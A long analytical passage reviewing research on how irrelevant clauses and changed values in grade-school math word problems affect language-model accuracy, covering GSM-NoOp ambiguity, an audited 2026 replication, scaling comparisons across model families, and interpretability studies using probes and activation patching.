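In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) defend a more general version of the idea. They argue that people write mathematics for other people, so the phrasing of a problem carries information that the bare equation does not. To test whether models pick up this information, they had GPT-4o write a word problem for an equation and then recover the equation from the word problem. It recovered the equation in its original order 52% of the time and in the reverse order only 0.2% of the time, although the two orders are logically equivalent. They suggest that sensitivity to irrelevant information may also be a response to how people communicate, not just a sign of brittleness. But their experiment contained no distractors, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

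The conversational explanation is similar to the one Mirzadeh and colleagues give. They suggest that models use every number because every number mattered in training, and a cooperative listener could learn the same expectation from the same problems. The two explanations differ in their predictions when no sensible reading makes the clause matter. A model that infers what the questioner meant should ignore the clause, while a model with a fixed habit of using every number should still use it.

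### Readings of three published problems

Outside researchers can't sort the GSM-NoOp clauses in this way, because Mirzadeh and colleagues released the GSM-Symbolic data but not the NoOp set, as Qu and Gomes (2026) note in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They can only examine the problems printed in the paper. Three of these appeared earlier:

| Problem | Answer if the clause doesn't matter | Answer if it does | Answer models gave |
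| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oliver's kiwis | 190 | 185, if small kiwis don't count | 185 |
| Liam's school supplies | $291 | $323.33, if the listed prices are last year's | $261.90 |
| Loaves and muffins | $60 | $39, if only the items kept count | $39 |

The donation problem is the most open to a second reading. It asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Taken literally, a plan to give bread away doesn't change what the bread cost. But the question includes the plan as a condition, and a questioner would have little reason to do that if it made no difference. o1-mini calculated the full costs of $90 and $30, then subtracted the donated items to find the cost of "what you're actually keeping". It answered that the loaves cost $39 more after accounting for the donations. Anyone reading the solution can tell which question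 it answers, but a score based on the final number counts it as a failure.

**Last year's prices.** The inflation clause also sits inside the question, after the word "assuming", which usually introduces something that the solver should use. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the problem clearly gives the prices as they are now, so Liam should pay $291. Suppose that a solver nevertheless took the listed prices to be last year's. Today's prices would then be higher, and the bill would be

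$291 / 0.9 ≈ $323.33

o1-preview went the other way. Its $261.90 is what the supplies would have cost last year, and the question asks what Liam should pay now. The wording may have encouraged the model to use the 10%, but ambiguity doesn't justify the answer it gave.

A solver can reach 185 only by assuming that a small kiwi isn't a kiwi or that Oliver threw the small ones away, and the story supports neither assumption. The word "but" could mislead a hasty reader. However, roughly half the fruit in most batches is smaller than average, and nobody would leave that half out of the count.

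The objection is strong for the donation problem and weak for the kiwi problem. In the inflation problem, it explains why the model used the clause but not how. Mirzadeh and colleagues picked these problems to illustrate failures, so the examples don't indicate how common ambiguous clauses are in the full set.

### A replication with an audit

A replication from March 2026, the one in which the drop nearly vanished once the ambiguous clauses were gone, tried to measure this. It tested GPT-4o, in the version that was current when the GSM-Symbolic paper appeared, and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The replicators had to write their own clauses:

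1. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each of the 100 templates.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant but plausible numerical clause for each question, with the three published NoOp problems as a guide to style. After the replicators dropped malformed results, 945 were left.
3. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, audited the clauses. They labelled each one truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.
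4. The three tested models answered the questions with the usual eight worked examples from GSM8K, and the last number in each response counted as the answer.

On the unaudited questions, the drop was close to the original one, in which GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The main analysis kept only the 117 clauses (12.4%) that GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant. With those clauses added, each model's accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower than without a clause. None of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the same was true when Claude Opus was the auditor.

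One clause that passed was "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off", in a question about a later period. One that failed was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", because it gives the solver a second price for the same item. In another rejected clause, officials reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. This plausibly changes the player's total, so a model that used the clause was probably right and the answer key wrong.

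The replicators conclude that the models were making a reasonable inference, since a questioner who mentions a fact presumably wants the solver to use it. They also infer that their clauses were much like the original ones, because the drop on their unaudited set was similar to the original drop. That is plausible, but a set with many mildly confusing clauses could produce the same drop as a set with fewer, worse ones. Opus was told to avoid ambiguity but still wrote mostly clauses that both auditors rejected, which at least shows that it is hard to write a clause that seems relevant but clearly isn't.

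### How large a drop the audit could miss

With only 117 questions, the audit can't detect small drops. Suppose that a model solves 95% of the questions when they have no added clause. If the answers are independent, the standard error of its score on 117 questions is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 117) ≈ 2.0 points

An observed drop would have to be about 4 points to be statistically significant. The true drop would have to be about 6 points for the test to detect it four times out of five. The questions come from at most 100 templates, so some of them share a story and add less information. If they provided only as much information as 60 independent questions, the true drop would have to be about 9 points for the test to detect it that often.

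This is still precise enough to rule out the original result for these clauses. At 63.1% accuracy, GPT-4o would have solved about 74 of the 117 questions, but it lost only 2 points and solved about 109. A drop of 5 points, however, could easily have gone unnoticed, and models lost about that much on average when the names and numbers in the questions changed. The audited result therefore doesn't show whether distractors still do more harm than new values for these three models.

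The second audit leaves a larger sample. Claude Opus kept about 36% of the clauses, or roughly 340, which by the same calculation would usually be enough to detect a drop of about 4 points. But this audit has a different weakness, because Opus wrote the clauses it judged and was also one of the models tested.

The auditors agreed only weakly after correcting for chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32. This is partly because GPT-5.5 was stricter, keeping 12.4% of the clauses while Opus kept 36%. If kappa compares only which clauses they kept, it couldn't exceed about 0.40 at those rates, even if Opus kept every clause that GPT-5.5 did. A kappa of 0.32 would then mean that Opus kept nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. So the auditors may largely have agreed on the clearest cases and disagreed about how strictly to judge the rest.

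How the clauses were selected is a more serious problem than how many there are. A model auditing a clause has to judge whether it is irrelevant, which a model solving the problem also has to do. If an irrelevant clause tends to fool language models, the auditing model may well label it ambiguous and remove it. The remaining clauses would be ones that models easily dismiss, so a negligible drop in accuracy on them would be unsurprising.

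Some of the audit's decisions suggest that this happened. The audit accepted a clause about Luis's days off in February because they belong to an earlier month. It rejected a clause about how much the same bags held last season, though that clause also describes the past. Many people would probably call both irrelevant. The second is harder to ignore because it gives a different value for a quantity the solver needs, much as last year's prices did in the question about Liam. Other accepted clauses were easier to ignore, such as a discount for buying 50 or more anchors in a question about a smaller purchase. Human auditors could have shown whether the rejected clauses were ambiguous to people or only difficult for models.

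### Distractors with less room for a second reading

If ambiguity were the whole explanation, plainly irrelevant numbers would do no harm. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) tested this with a dataset called PROBLEMATHIC, whose designers set three rules for what someone may add to a problem:

- A new quantity must not be related to, or derived from, one already in the problem.
- It must not have the same unit as any of them.
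- The new text must not give further numerical information about them.

Each of the three NoOp clauses breaks at least one of these rules. The small kiwis and donated loaves have the same units as quantities in the problem, and last year's prices are calculated from this year's.

The designers wrote the altered test problems by hand. In one, Louis eats 54 Lemon Heads, which come in packages of six, and the solver has to find how many boxes he ate. The added text gives the sweets' acidity and a maximum safe intake of acid. It is hard to see how either could affect the number of boxes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over one-step and longer problems and over prompts with zero, one and two worked examples:

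| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant numbers | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.7 | 78.6 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 86.6 | 70.7 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large | 90.1 | 70.9 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90.0 | 69.4 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 73.4 | 42.9 | 30.5 |

These were large models for 2024, and their accuracy fell by far more than the smallest drop the audited replication could have detected. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the reported percentages for one-step problems fit 80 original problems but only 61 altered ones, so the two sets can't consist entirely of matched pairs. Some of the handwritten problems are also confusing. One has a shop put six one-pound toy bears on each shelf, then says that a shelf's capacity is "only 3 pounds" but that it can hold ten without breaking. A solver might reasonably doubt that there are six bears on each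 shelf. Another type of added clause breaks the rule about units by mentioning scoops of sugar for cookies in a question about brownies.

The same team used a prompt to generate further altered problems, and two of its members, neither of whom had written the prompt, graded 310 of them. On average, they gave 49% the top grade, for irrelevant numbers that had no effect on the solution. Another 27% had numbers that shared a unit or were closely tied to the context but did not change the answer. In 18%, the added numbers revealed part of the calculation and made the problem easier, and in 6% they made the stated answer wrong. Agreement between the graders (kappa) was 0.59 on the four grades and 0.77 on whether a clause was acceptable, meaning it received one of the top two grades.

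The human graders accepted 76% of the clauses, while the models in the 2026 audit accepted 12% and 36%. Both the clauses and the standard differed. The human graders mainly checked whether the added numbers changed the answer. The replicators rejected any clause that a reasonable solver might include in the calculation, which ruled out many clauses that don't change the correct answer.

The team also generated an altered version of GSM8K, on which five models lost 2.4 to 5.7 points when prompted without worked examples. If 6% of those problems also had wrong reference answers, a model with 65% accuracy would lose about 4 points from this alone. Faulty clauses could therefore account for much of the drop, though the problems that became easier would partly offset their effect.

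Some wrong answers make no sense however the problem is read. Manuel has $177 and wants $500 in 19 weeks, so he must save $323 / 19 = $17 a week. The added sentence says that he can withdraw from the account every two months. A model divided the $323 by the eight weeks in two months and answered $40.37. Manuel would still have 19 weeks to save even if the withdrawals mattered, as a cooperative listener might expect.

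Results with other carefully controlled distractors are mixed. Llama-3.3-70B lost 17 points on clauses that Qu and Gomes hand-selected. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta did worse as Yang and colleagues added more distractors that were irrelevant by construction. By contrast, GPT-4 lost only 2.5 points on distractors that Li and colleagues had annotators correct. In Bangla, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B lost at least 14 points on distractors that Al Nazi and colleagues added without altering the original text.

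The models that lost a lot of accuracy are all older or smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so their failures don't conflict with its audited result. GPT-4o's result is harder to explain, because it lost almost nothing on the audited clauses while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, which date from the same year, lost 15 and 21 points on PROBLEMATHIC. Either GPT-4o was much better at ignoring plainly irrelevant numbers, or the numbers left after the audit were easier to ignore. Testing GPT-4o on the handwritten problems would help show which explanation is right.

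### How people do with irrelevant numbers

Calling a model's reading unreasonable implies that people would read the question differently. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that people very rarely make mistakes in grade-school calculations, but they report no human scores on GSM-NoOp. The Los Angeles Times column *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think* (2024) told readers who got 190 kiwis that they had done as well as the average grade-school child, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had not tested any children.

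Studies of children solving other word problems have found mixed effects of irrelevant information. In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, irrelevant numbers did not significantly affect the accuracy of pupils in grades 3 to 6 (p = 0.42), but a second arithmetic step multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about 0.4. In contrast, for the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, one irrelevant clause reduced accuracy more than two clauses that required extra work.

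*Word problems*, a review of research on what makes such problems difficult, reports instead that irrelevant information reduces students' accuracy, because they believe they should use every number. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which it reduced the accuracy of some children and even adults. So people can have the habit that Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute to models, and may learn it in much the same way, from exercises in which every number matters. Teachers still mark the resulting answers wrong. Boguraev and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the conversational view, note that students do better when they first build a mental picture of the story than when they react to keywords such as "in total".

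None of this shows how people would answer the questions with disputed clauses. A direct test would give the replication's 945 questions to adults and compare their answers with the models'. If most adults also answered $39 for the loaves, the answer key would need changing. But 185 would still be an error for the kiwis if most adults answered 190, even if the inference behind 185 is a natural one.

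## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Larger and newer models solve more of the original problems, and the strongest models also lose less accuracy when the problems change. But size alone is a poor guide to these losses, and the two main benchmarks give different results on which loss shrinks with size. On GSM-Symbolic, Google's larger Gemma2 models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the smaller ones when values changed, but about as much when irrelevant clauses were added. On GSM-Plus, larger models lost far less to distractors than smaller models did, but no less to new numbers.

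Nearly all of the scores below come from models released in 2024 or earlier. They show how the drops in accuracy from changed values and irrelevant clauses varied as models improved, but they don't describe current systems.

### Both drops on one scale

The table gives both drops in percentage points, with the relative drop in brackets. The GSM-Symbolic rows use results from Mirzadeh and colleagues. In these rows, the drop for new values is measured from the 100 original problems to the versions with new names and numbers, and the drop for a distractor is measured from those new versions to the NoOp versions. The GSM-Plus rows use baseline scores that Gao and colleagues recorded before applying their own training method. In these rows, both drops are measured from the original problems, and "new values" means numbers of the same length.

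| Benchmark and model | Original | New values | Distractor | Drop, new values | Drop, distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GSM-Symbolic** | | | | | |
| Gemma2-2b-it | 46.0 | 40.1 | 15.7 | 5.9 (13%) | 24.4 (61%) |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 | 7.9 (9%) | 56.8 (72%) |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 | 3.7 (4%) | 58.3 (66%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 4.3 (5%) | 62.7 (78%) |
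| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 83.7 | 24.5 | 5.3 (6%) | 59.2 (71%) |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 29.4 | 6.5 (7%) | 53.1 (64%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 3.3 (3%) | 37.6 (41%) |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 0.1 (0%) | 31.8 (34%) |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 | −1.5 (−2%) | 28.5 (30%) |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 3.3 (3%) | 15.3 (17%) |
| **GSM-Plus** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.4 | 39.6 | 22.7 | 2.8 (7%) | 19.7 (47%) |
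| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.0 | 61.9 | 44.9 | 5.1 (8%) | 22.1 (33%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.2 | 74.3 | 63.5 | 6.9 (8%) | 17.7 (22%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0 | 83.2 | 79.4 | 5.8 (6%) | 9.6 (11%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.8 | 84.5 | 76.3 | 7.3 (8%) | 15.5 (17%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.2 | 43.2 | 27.9 | 2.0 (4%) | 17.3 (38%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.5 | 71.7 | 60.7 | 7.8 (10%) | 18.8 (24%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7 | 78.5 | 74.0 | 7.1 (8%) | 11.7 (14%) |

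Every model in the table lost more to distractors than to new values.

### Gemma2 and the other families on GSM-Symbolic

As Gemma2 grows from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the share of its accuracy that it loses when a problem's values change falls from 13% to 4%. The share it loses when an irrelevant (NoOp) clause is added stays between 61% and 72%. In percentage points, the NoOp drop more than doubles, mostly because the 2B model's accuracy was only 40% before the clause was added.

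The NoOp result is solid, but the trend for new values is weak. Each original score comes from 100 problems and has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points, which is as large as the differences between the three models' drops. Microsoft's Phi-3 models show the opposite trend, with drops of 4.3, 5.3 and 6.5 points from the smallest model to the largest.

Repeated values in the original results are also a problem. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2-2b have identical scores on the original problems and on the new values, but different NoOp scores (8.8% and 15.7%). If the 40.1% belongs to the base version, the 24.4-point NoOp drop in the table is between two different models. The 9B versions share all three scores. Only the 27B row is unaffected, because the team tested a single version of that model.

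Gao's group also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on GSM-Symbolic. The relative drop with new names and numbers was 10.6% for the 0.5B model, 12.9% for 1.5B, 11.5% for 3B and 5.0% for 7B. The largest model again had the smallest drop, but the drop did not shrink steadily with size. Gao's group did not test NoOp clauses.

### The opposite pattern on GSM-Plus

On GSM-Plus, Qwen2.5 models of every size lost 6% to 8% of their accuracy when the numbers in the problems were changed. When irrelevant information was added, larger models lost less. The loss fell from 47% at 0.5B to 11% at 7B for Qwen2.5, and from 38% at 1B to 14% at 8B for Llama. Each score comes from 1,319 problems, so chance can't explain why the loss fell this much.

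One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two benchmarks use very different clauses. Mathstral-7B, a math model from Mistral, was tested on both, and Gao's group based their prompt on the one Mirzadeh's team used. The model scored almost the same on the original problems, at 80.0% and 80.7%. NoOp clauses reduced its accuracy by 72% (from 74.0% to 20.4%), but GSM-Plus distractors reduced it by only 16% (from 80.7% to 68.1%). Since the model was the same, most of the gap must come from the test problems.

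A larger model may well get better at dismissing a plainly irrelevant sentence, like most of the corrected GSM-Plus distractors, without getting better at dismissing an ambiguous NoOp clause. This would explain why size helped on GSM-Plus but hardly at all on GSM-NoOp, at least among open models. It remains a guess until someone tests a whole family of models on audited and unaudited clauses of the same kind.

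Larger models lose less accuracy when the numbers get harder. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 15% of its accuracy when numbers gained digits and 32% when whole numbers became decimals or fractions, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 6% and 9%. These separate scores show that size helps mainly with harder values. Gao's group mostly report the average of the three numerical changes, which makes size seem to help with new values in general. On that average, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 34.8% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.1%.

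### Math training and the choice of base model

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. Li and colleagues tested several groups of models that share a base model, LLaMA-2, but have different extra training in math, or none. The table gives relative drops averaged over seven of the eight GSM-Plus changes, leaving out the problems with a deleted fact, which nearly all of these models failed:

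| Model | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2, no extra training | 30.9% | 25.6% | 19.4% |
| Abel | 29.0% | 22.6% | 18.8% |
| MetaMath | 26.7% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| MAmmoTH | 30.5% | 25.2% | 19.6% |

The relative drop in accuracy shrinks with model size in every row. Math training affected the drop much less than size did, although it greatly raised accuracy. At 7B, Abel solved 59.5% of the original problems and plain LLaMA-2 solved 13.4%, yet the two lost nearly the same share of their accuracy when the problems changed. At 70B, MetaMath lost a slightly larger share than plain LLaMA-2. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the plain LLaMA-2 models saw eight worked examples in their prompts.

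These averages include reversed questions and added relevant clauses, so they don't isolate the effect of changed values or of irrelevant clauses. Li et al. report that irrelevant clauses affected larger models less, and that they reduced Abel-70B's accuracy by a smaller share than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. This agrees with the results for Qwen and Llama.

Changing the base model improved robustness about as much as a tenfold increase in size. Li's team tested a 7B model built on Mistral-7B and trained on the same math data as MetaMath. Its relative drop over the seven changes was 21.5%, compared with 26.7% for the 7B MetaMath model built on LLaMA-2 and 22.1% for the 70B one.

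The math-specialised version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 37 more of the 1,319 original problems than the general version and 36 more of the reworded ones, but 41 fewer of those with distractors. Specialised training may have made the model more likely to use every number in its calculations, since math exercises seldom include numbers that the solver should ignore. One pair of models is weak evidence for this explanation, but it shows that better scores on ordinary problems don't guarantee better scores with distractors.

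### Newer versions of the same model

Two versions of Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model allow a comparison in which size stays constant. Between version 0.1 and version 0.3, accuracy on the 100 original GSM-Symbolic problems rose from 42% to 56%:

| Version | Original | New values | NoOp clause | Drop, new values | Drop, NoOp clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 | 11.5 (27%) | 20.4 (67%) |
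| 0.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 6.0 (11%) | 34.1 (68%) |

The newer version's accuracy fell much less than the older version's when the values changed, but adding a NoOp clause cut both versions' accuracy by two-thirds. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that more recent models declined more on NoOp problems than older ones. That is true here in percentage points, but only because the newer version started with higher accuracy.

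Only OpenAI's models show a marked improvement on NoOp clauses. GPT-4o-mini lost 41% of its accuracy and GPT-4o lost 34%, compared with 61% to 78% for the Gemma2 and Phi-3 models in the table. OpenAI has not disclosed its models' sizes or training details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to scale.

### A study that found no effect of size

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, set out to test whether larger models hold up better, and concluded that they don't. They gave 13 models GSM8K problems with four kinds of addition:

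- **Documents.** Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles filled up to 90% of the text that the model could take in at once.
- **Background.** The model under test wrote extra details about the story, such as that a woman who eats omelettes is "a fitness enthusiast".
- **Odd instructions.** The prompt ended with a request such as to put the name of a colour before every adjective.
- **Both** background and an odd instruction.

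Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 56 points with documents, 7 with background, 9 with odd instructions, and 13 with background and odd instructions together. The paper reports these figures as percentage differences, but they must be percentage points, because nearly all of them are multiples of 1/56 and each test had 56 questions.

The largest average losses came from Mixtral-8x22B, which uses 39 billion parameters for each token, and Command R+, which has about 100 billion. Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters had losses in the middle of the range. Chatziveroglou and colleagues infer from this that architecture, training data or tuning probably matters more than size.

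The separate results are less clear-cut. The table gives the drop in percentage points for nine of the models:

| Model | Background added | Documents added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 5.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 3.6 | 83.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 39.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 17.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 62.5 |
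| o1-preview | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Of the four tests, the background test is the closest to an ordinary distractor, although the added details often contain no numbers. Larger Llama models did better, and the larger Gemma-2 did better by one question, but the larger Mixtral did not. With 56 questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Each model also wrote its own background, so the test differed from model to model.

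The document test dominates the average, and it is a bad way to compare model sizes. Models that can take in more text were given more irrelevant text. Many models then stopped answering and repeated phrases until they reached the length limit. Llama-3.1-8B did this on every question, so its 75-point drop is its entire original score. When models fail this way, those with the highest original scores lose the most points. The study therefore gives good evidence that many irrelevant documents can overwhelm a model, but little evidence about whether larger models handle a single irrelevant clause better.

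Chatziveroglou's team also expected accuracy to fall more on problems with more steps. The losses varied by only 5 to 10 points with the number of steps, and in no clear direction. Yang and colleagues had reported that distractors do more harm in longer problems, although their accuracy figures supported this only weakly.

### Reasoning at length before answering

OpenAI's o1 models write a long chain of thought before they answer. NoOp clauses reduced their accuracy less than that of the company's other models at the time: by 30% for o1-mini compared with 41% for GPT-4o-mini, and by 17% for o1-preview compared with 34% for GPT-4o. Changing the values hardly affected any of the four models. When questions were placed among the irrelevant documents, o1-preview lost 2 of 56, compared with 35 for GPT-4o.

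Long reasoning is a plausible cause, since it lets a model reconsider whether a clause matters. But Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that better training data and later stages of training may also have contributed, and comparing finished products can't separate these causes. A better test varies the amount of reasoning in a single model.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of models' reasoning in two ways. First, they asked for more or less reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" with a length limit, or OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. Second, they left the length unspecified, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On their counting questions, where the answer is always 2, longer reasoning lowered most models' accuracy, particularly when the length was unspecified. OpenAI's o3 was more stable than most, perhaps partly because it wrote less than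 the other models on the questions with mathematical distractors.

They found that longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM8K or on GSM-IC, which adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem. The difference may depend partly on how much reasoning the problems require. All the models almost always answered the apple-and-orange counting questions correctly with very little reasoning, so more reasoning could lower their accuracy but hardly raise it. A GSM8K problem takes several steps, and a model needs to write out at least some of them. The counting questions also contained up to five distractors that looked like puzzles to solve, while the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC were mostly easy for 2025 models to dismiss. Nobody has published the same test on NoOp clauses, which are harder to dismiss and appear in problems that require reasoning.

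The harm from long reasoning also seems to differ from any harm that comes with model size. Gema's team tested models on several tasks where earlier researchers had found that larger models did worse, and longer reasoning made little difference.

Outside mathematics, reasoning before answering usually helps. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested how models judge causes and effects under eight conditions, some of which included irrelevant context. For several models, writing a chain of thought made the answers more consistent across conditions. The effect was strong for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small Google model, while the larger Gemini-2.5-pro was nearly unaffected by the conditions. The study compared answering directly with reasoning first, so its results don't conflict with the finding that very long reasoning can hurt.

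### Results for newer models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) is the most recent test on the GSM-Symbolic seed problems, but its models are older. It compared GPT-4o-mini with two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed as distracting context increased. It also collapsed when the context simply became longer, so length may explain part of its failure. The two stronger models also coped with most changes of format and wording. They are newer than GPT-4o-mini and can reason at length, and the result doesn't show which of these advantages helped. The study's prompts differ from those in earlier work, and the paper warns against comparing the numbers directly.

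The newest models with published results on irrelevant clauses are Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost at most 2 points on audited distractors. The study that tested them compared problems with and without an irrelevant clause, but all of the problems already had new values, so it did not measure the effect of changing the values. There appear to be no published results on either change for models released in late 2026.

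It would not take a new benchmark to fill this gap. If a current model solved 97% of the 1,319 distractor problems in GSM-Plus, the standard error of its score would be

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,319) ≈ 0.5 points

A difference of about 2 points between new numbers and distractors would then usually be detectable. A smaller difference would be hard to interpret anyway, because faulty problems and wrong reference answers could produce a gap of about that size.

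## Measurements inside the model

Accuracy scores measure how often changing a problem leads to a wrong answer, but not where in the computation the error arises. A wrong total for Oliver's kiwis could come from a bad plan or from a good plan with a wrong number in it. Several groups have looked for the difference in the network's activity. This requires open models, because researchers must read and alter the numbers inside the model.

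### Reading and altering a network's states

For each token of a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one reads these numbers and adds to them. After the last layer, the list for the latest token determines what the model writes next.

Each layer consists of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token separately. If the answer depends on the 16 eggs in the first sentence of Janet's problem, some attention head has to copy that number to a later token.

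A **linear probe**, one of the two main methods for studying a model's internal activity, is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from the residual stream at one layer, such as whether the problem mentions ducks. If the probe does well on new problems, the residual stream at that layer contains the information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

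A probe can also seem to find a calculation that the model never did. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) used problems like this one: Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, which leaves 47. A probe could recover the intermediate total, 60, even if the model never added 30 and 30, because 60 is also 47 + 13. A state that holds the answer and a copy of the 13 would be enough.

**Activation patching** tests which internal states the model uses to produce its answer. The researchers run the model on two problems and, at one layer, replace some of the second problem's states with those from the first. If the model then gives the answer to the first problem, those states carried the information that determined the answer.

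### The operation comes before the numbers

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, used patching to separate the plan from the values in Llama-3 8B. Their problems took only one or two steps, and the model had to answer at once, without a chain of thought. In one pair, the first problem is an addition (5 + 3 = 8) and the second a subtraction (11 − 7 = 4). They copied the state at the last token of the first problem into the second, one layer at a time:

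- At layers 13 and 14, the probability of 18 rose. This is 11 + 7, the first problem's operation applied to the second problem's numbers.
- At layers 15 and 16, the answer shifted towards 8, because the copied state now included the first problem's numbers too.
- By layer 18, the model gave 8, since the copied state held everything needed for the calculation.

So the network selected an operation before it brought in the numbers. Cheng's team also copied internal states from a problem with letters in place of numbers, whose answer was x − y, into the problem with 5 and 3. The model's top answer changed from 8 (5 + 3) to 2 (5 − 3). The network apparently represents subtraction in a form that doesn't depend on the particular numbers or story.

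Cheng and colleagues call this abstract-then-compute, and they think the computing step causes most failures. Without a chain of thought, models were much better at writing the right expression for a GSM8K problem than at calculating its value. Letting four models write out their working raised accuracy by 59 points on calculating a given expression, but by only 7 points on writing an expression with letters. They suggest that the drops in accuracy on changed problems, including those in GSM-Symbolic, may therefore come mainly from arithmetic errors.

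Arithmetic errors explain the effect of changed numbers more plausibly than that of distractors. The models that answered 185 kiwis made no arithmetic mistake. The models in GSM-Symbolic also wrote out their working, which removes most of the arithmetic trouble. Some models had difficulty writing the right expression, including Llama-3 8B, which managed it for only 45.7% of the problems with letters in place of numbers.

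### Four stages in Llama-3.3-70B

Qu and Gomes divide the process more finely and apply it to distractors. Their main model is Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They illustrate their four stages with Janet's ducks:

1. **Schema abstraction** removes the story. Janet and the ducks disappear, and what remains is a quantity produced, two quantities used up and a remainder sold at some price.
2. **Operation planning** settles the calculation, (x − y − z) × u.
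3. **Operand binding** puts in the values, which gives (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. **Computation** produces 18.

In the notation used earlier for Janet's problem, planning corresponds to finding f and binding to filling in v. An instantiation shift changes v, while a distractor changes neither f nor v.

To find where one stage ends and the next begins, they recorded the state just before the model gives its answer. They used 1,200 GSM-Symbolic problems that the model had solved without a chain of thought, and compared these states at every layer. If problems from different templates become less alike but two versions of one template stay alike, the network is separating kinds of problem and ignoring their particular numbers. When versions of the same template also become less alike, the numbers have arrived. Probes then tested what the states contained:

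| Layer | What becomes less alike | What probes can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | Different templates | Names and objects fall from 78% to 53%, near chance, while operators (+, −, ×, ÷) rise |
| 36 | Different templates, again | No clear change |
| 40 | Versions of the same template | The problem's numbers jump from chance to 77% |
| 80 | Both | The final answer, which was at chance at layer 40, reaches 93% |

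The probes support three of the four boundaries but show no boundary at layer 36, where planning is supposed to end. Qu and Gomes point out that a plan has no single correct label for a probe to predict, since many formulas are equivalent. The evidence for the planning stage, which matters most for distractors, therefore depends on patching.

For this they paired each problem with a version that has one added relevant clause, and so needs one more operation. They padded the shorter problem with harmless text to make the two equally long. At one layer, they replaced the longer problem's states at every question token with those from the shorter problem, and then let the model write its solution. They measured the effect on the log-probability ℓ of the longer problem's correct answer:

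patching effect = (ℓ after patching − ℓ for the longer problem) / (ℓ for the shorter problem − ℓ for the longer problem)

An effect of 1 means that the model behaves as if it had been asked the shorter problem, and 0 means that the patch changes nothing. The effect should be about 1 at the first layer, because swapping every question state there amounts to swapping the question, so the informative result is the layer at which it falls. It stayed at about 1 up to layer 22 and had dropped to 0.21 by layer 36. After that, replacing the question states made little difference, presumably because the network had already extracted the information needed to choose the operations.

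In another test, they gave the model the longer problem with a written solution that left out the extra step. Normally the model should continue the solution because a step is missing. They then replaced only the state at the end of that solution with the corresponding state from the shorter problem. This had little effect at layer 30 (0.08), but at layer 36 it made the model nearly as ready to give its answer as it was for the shorter problem (0.88).

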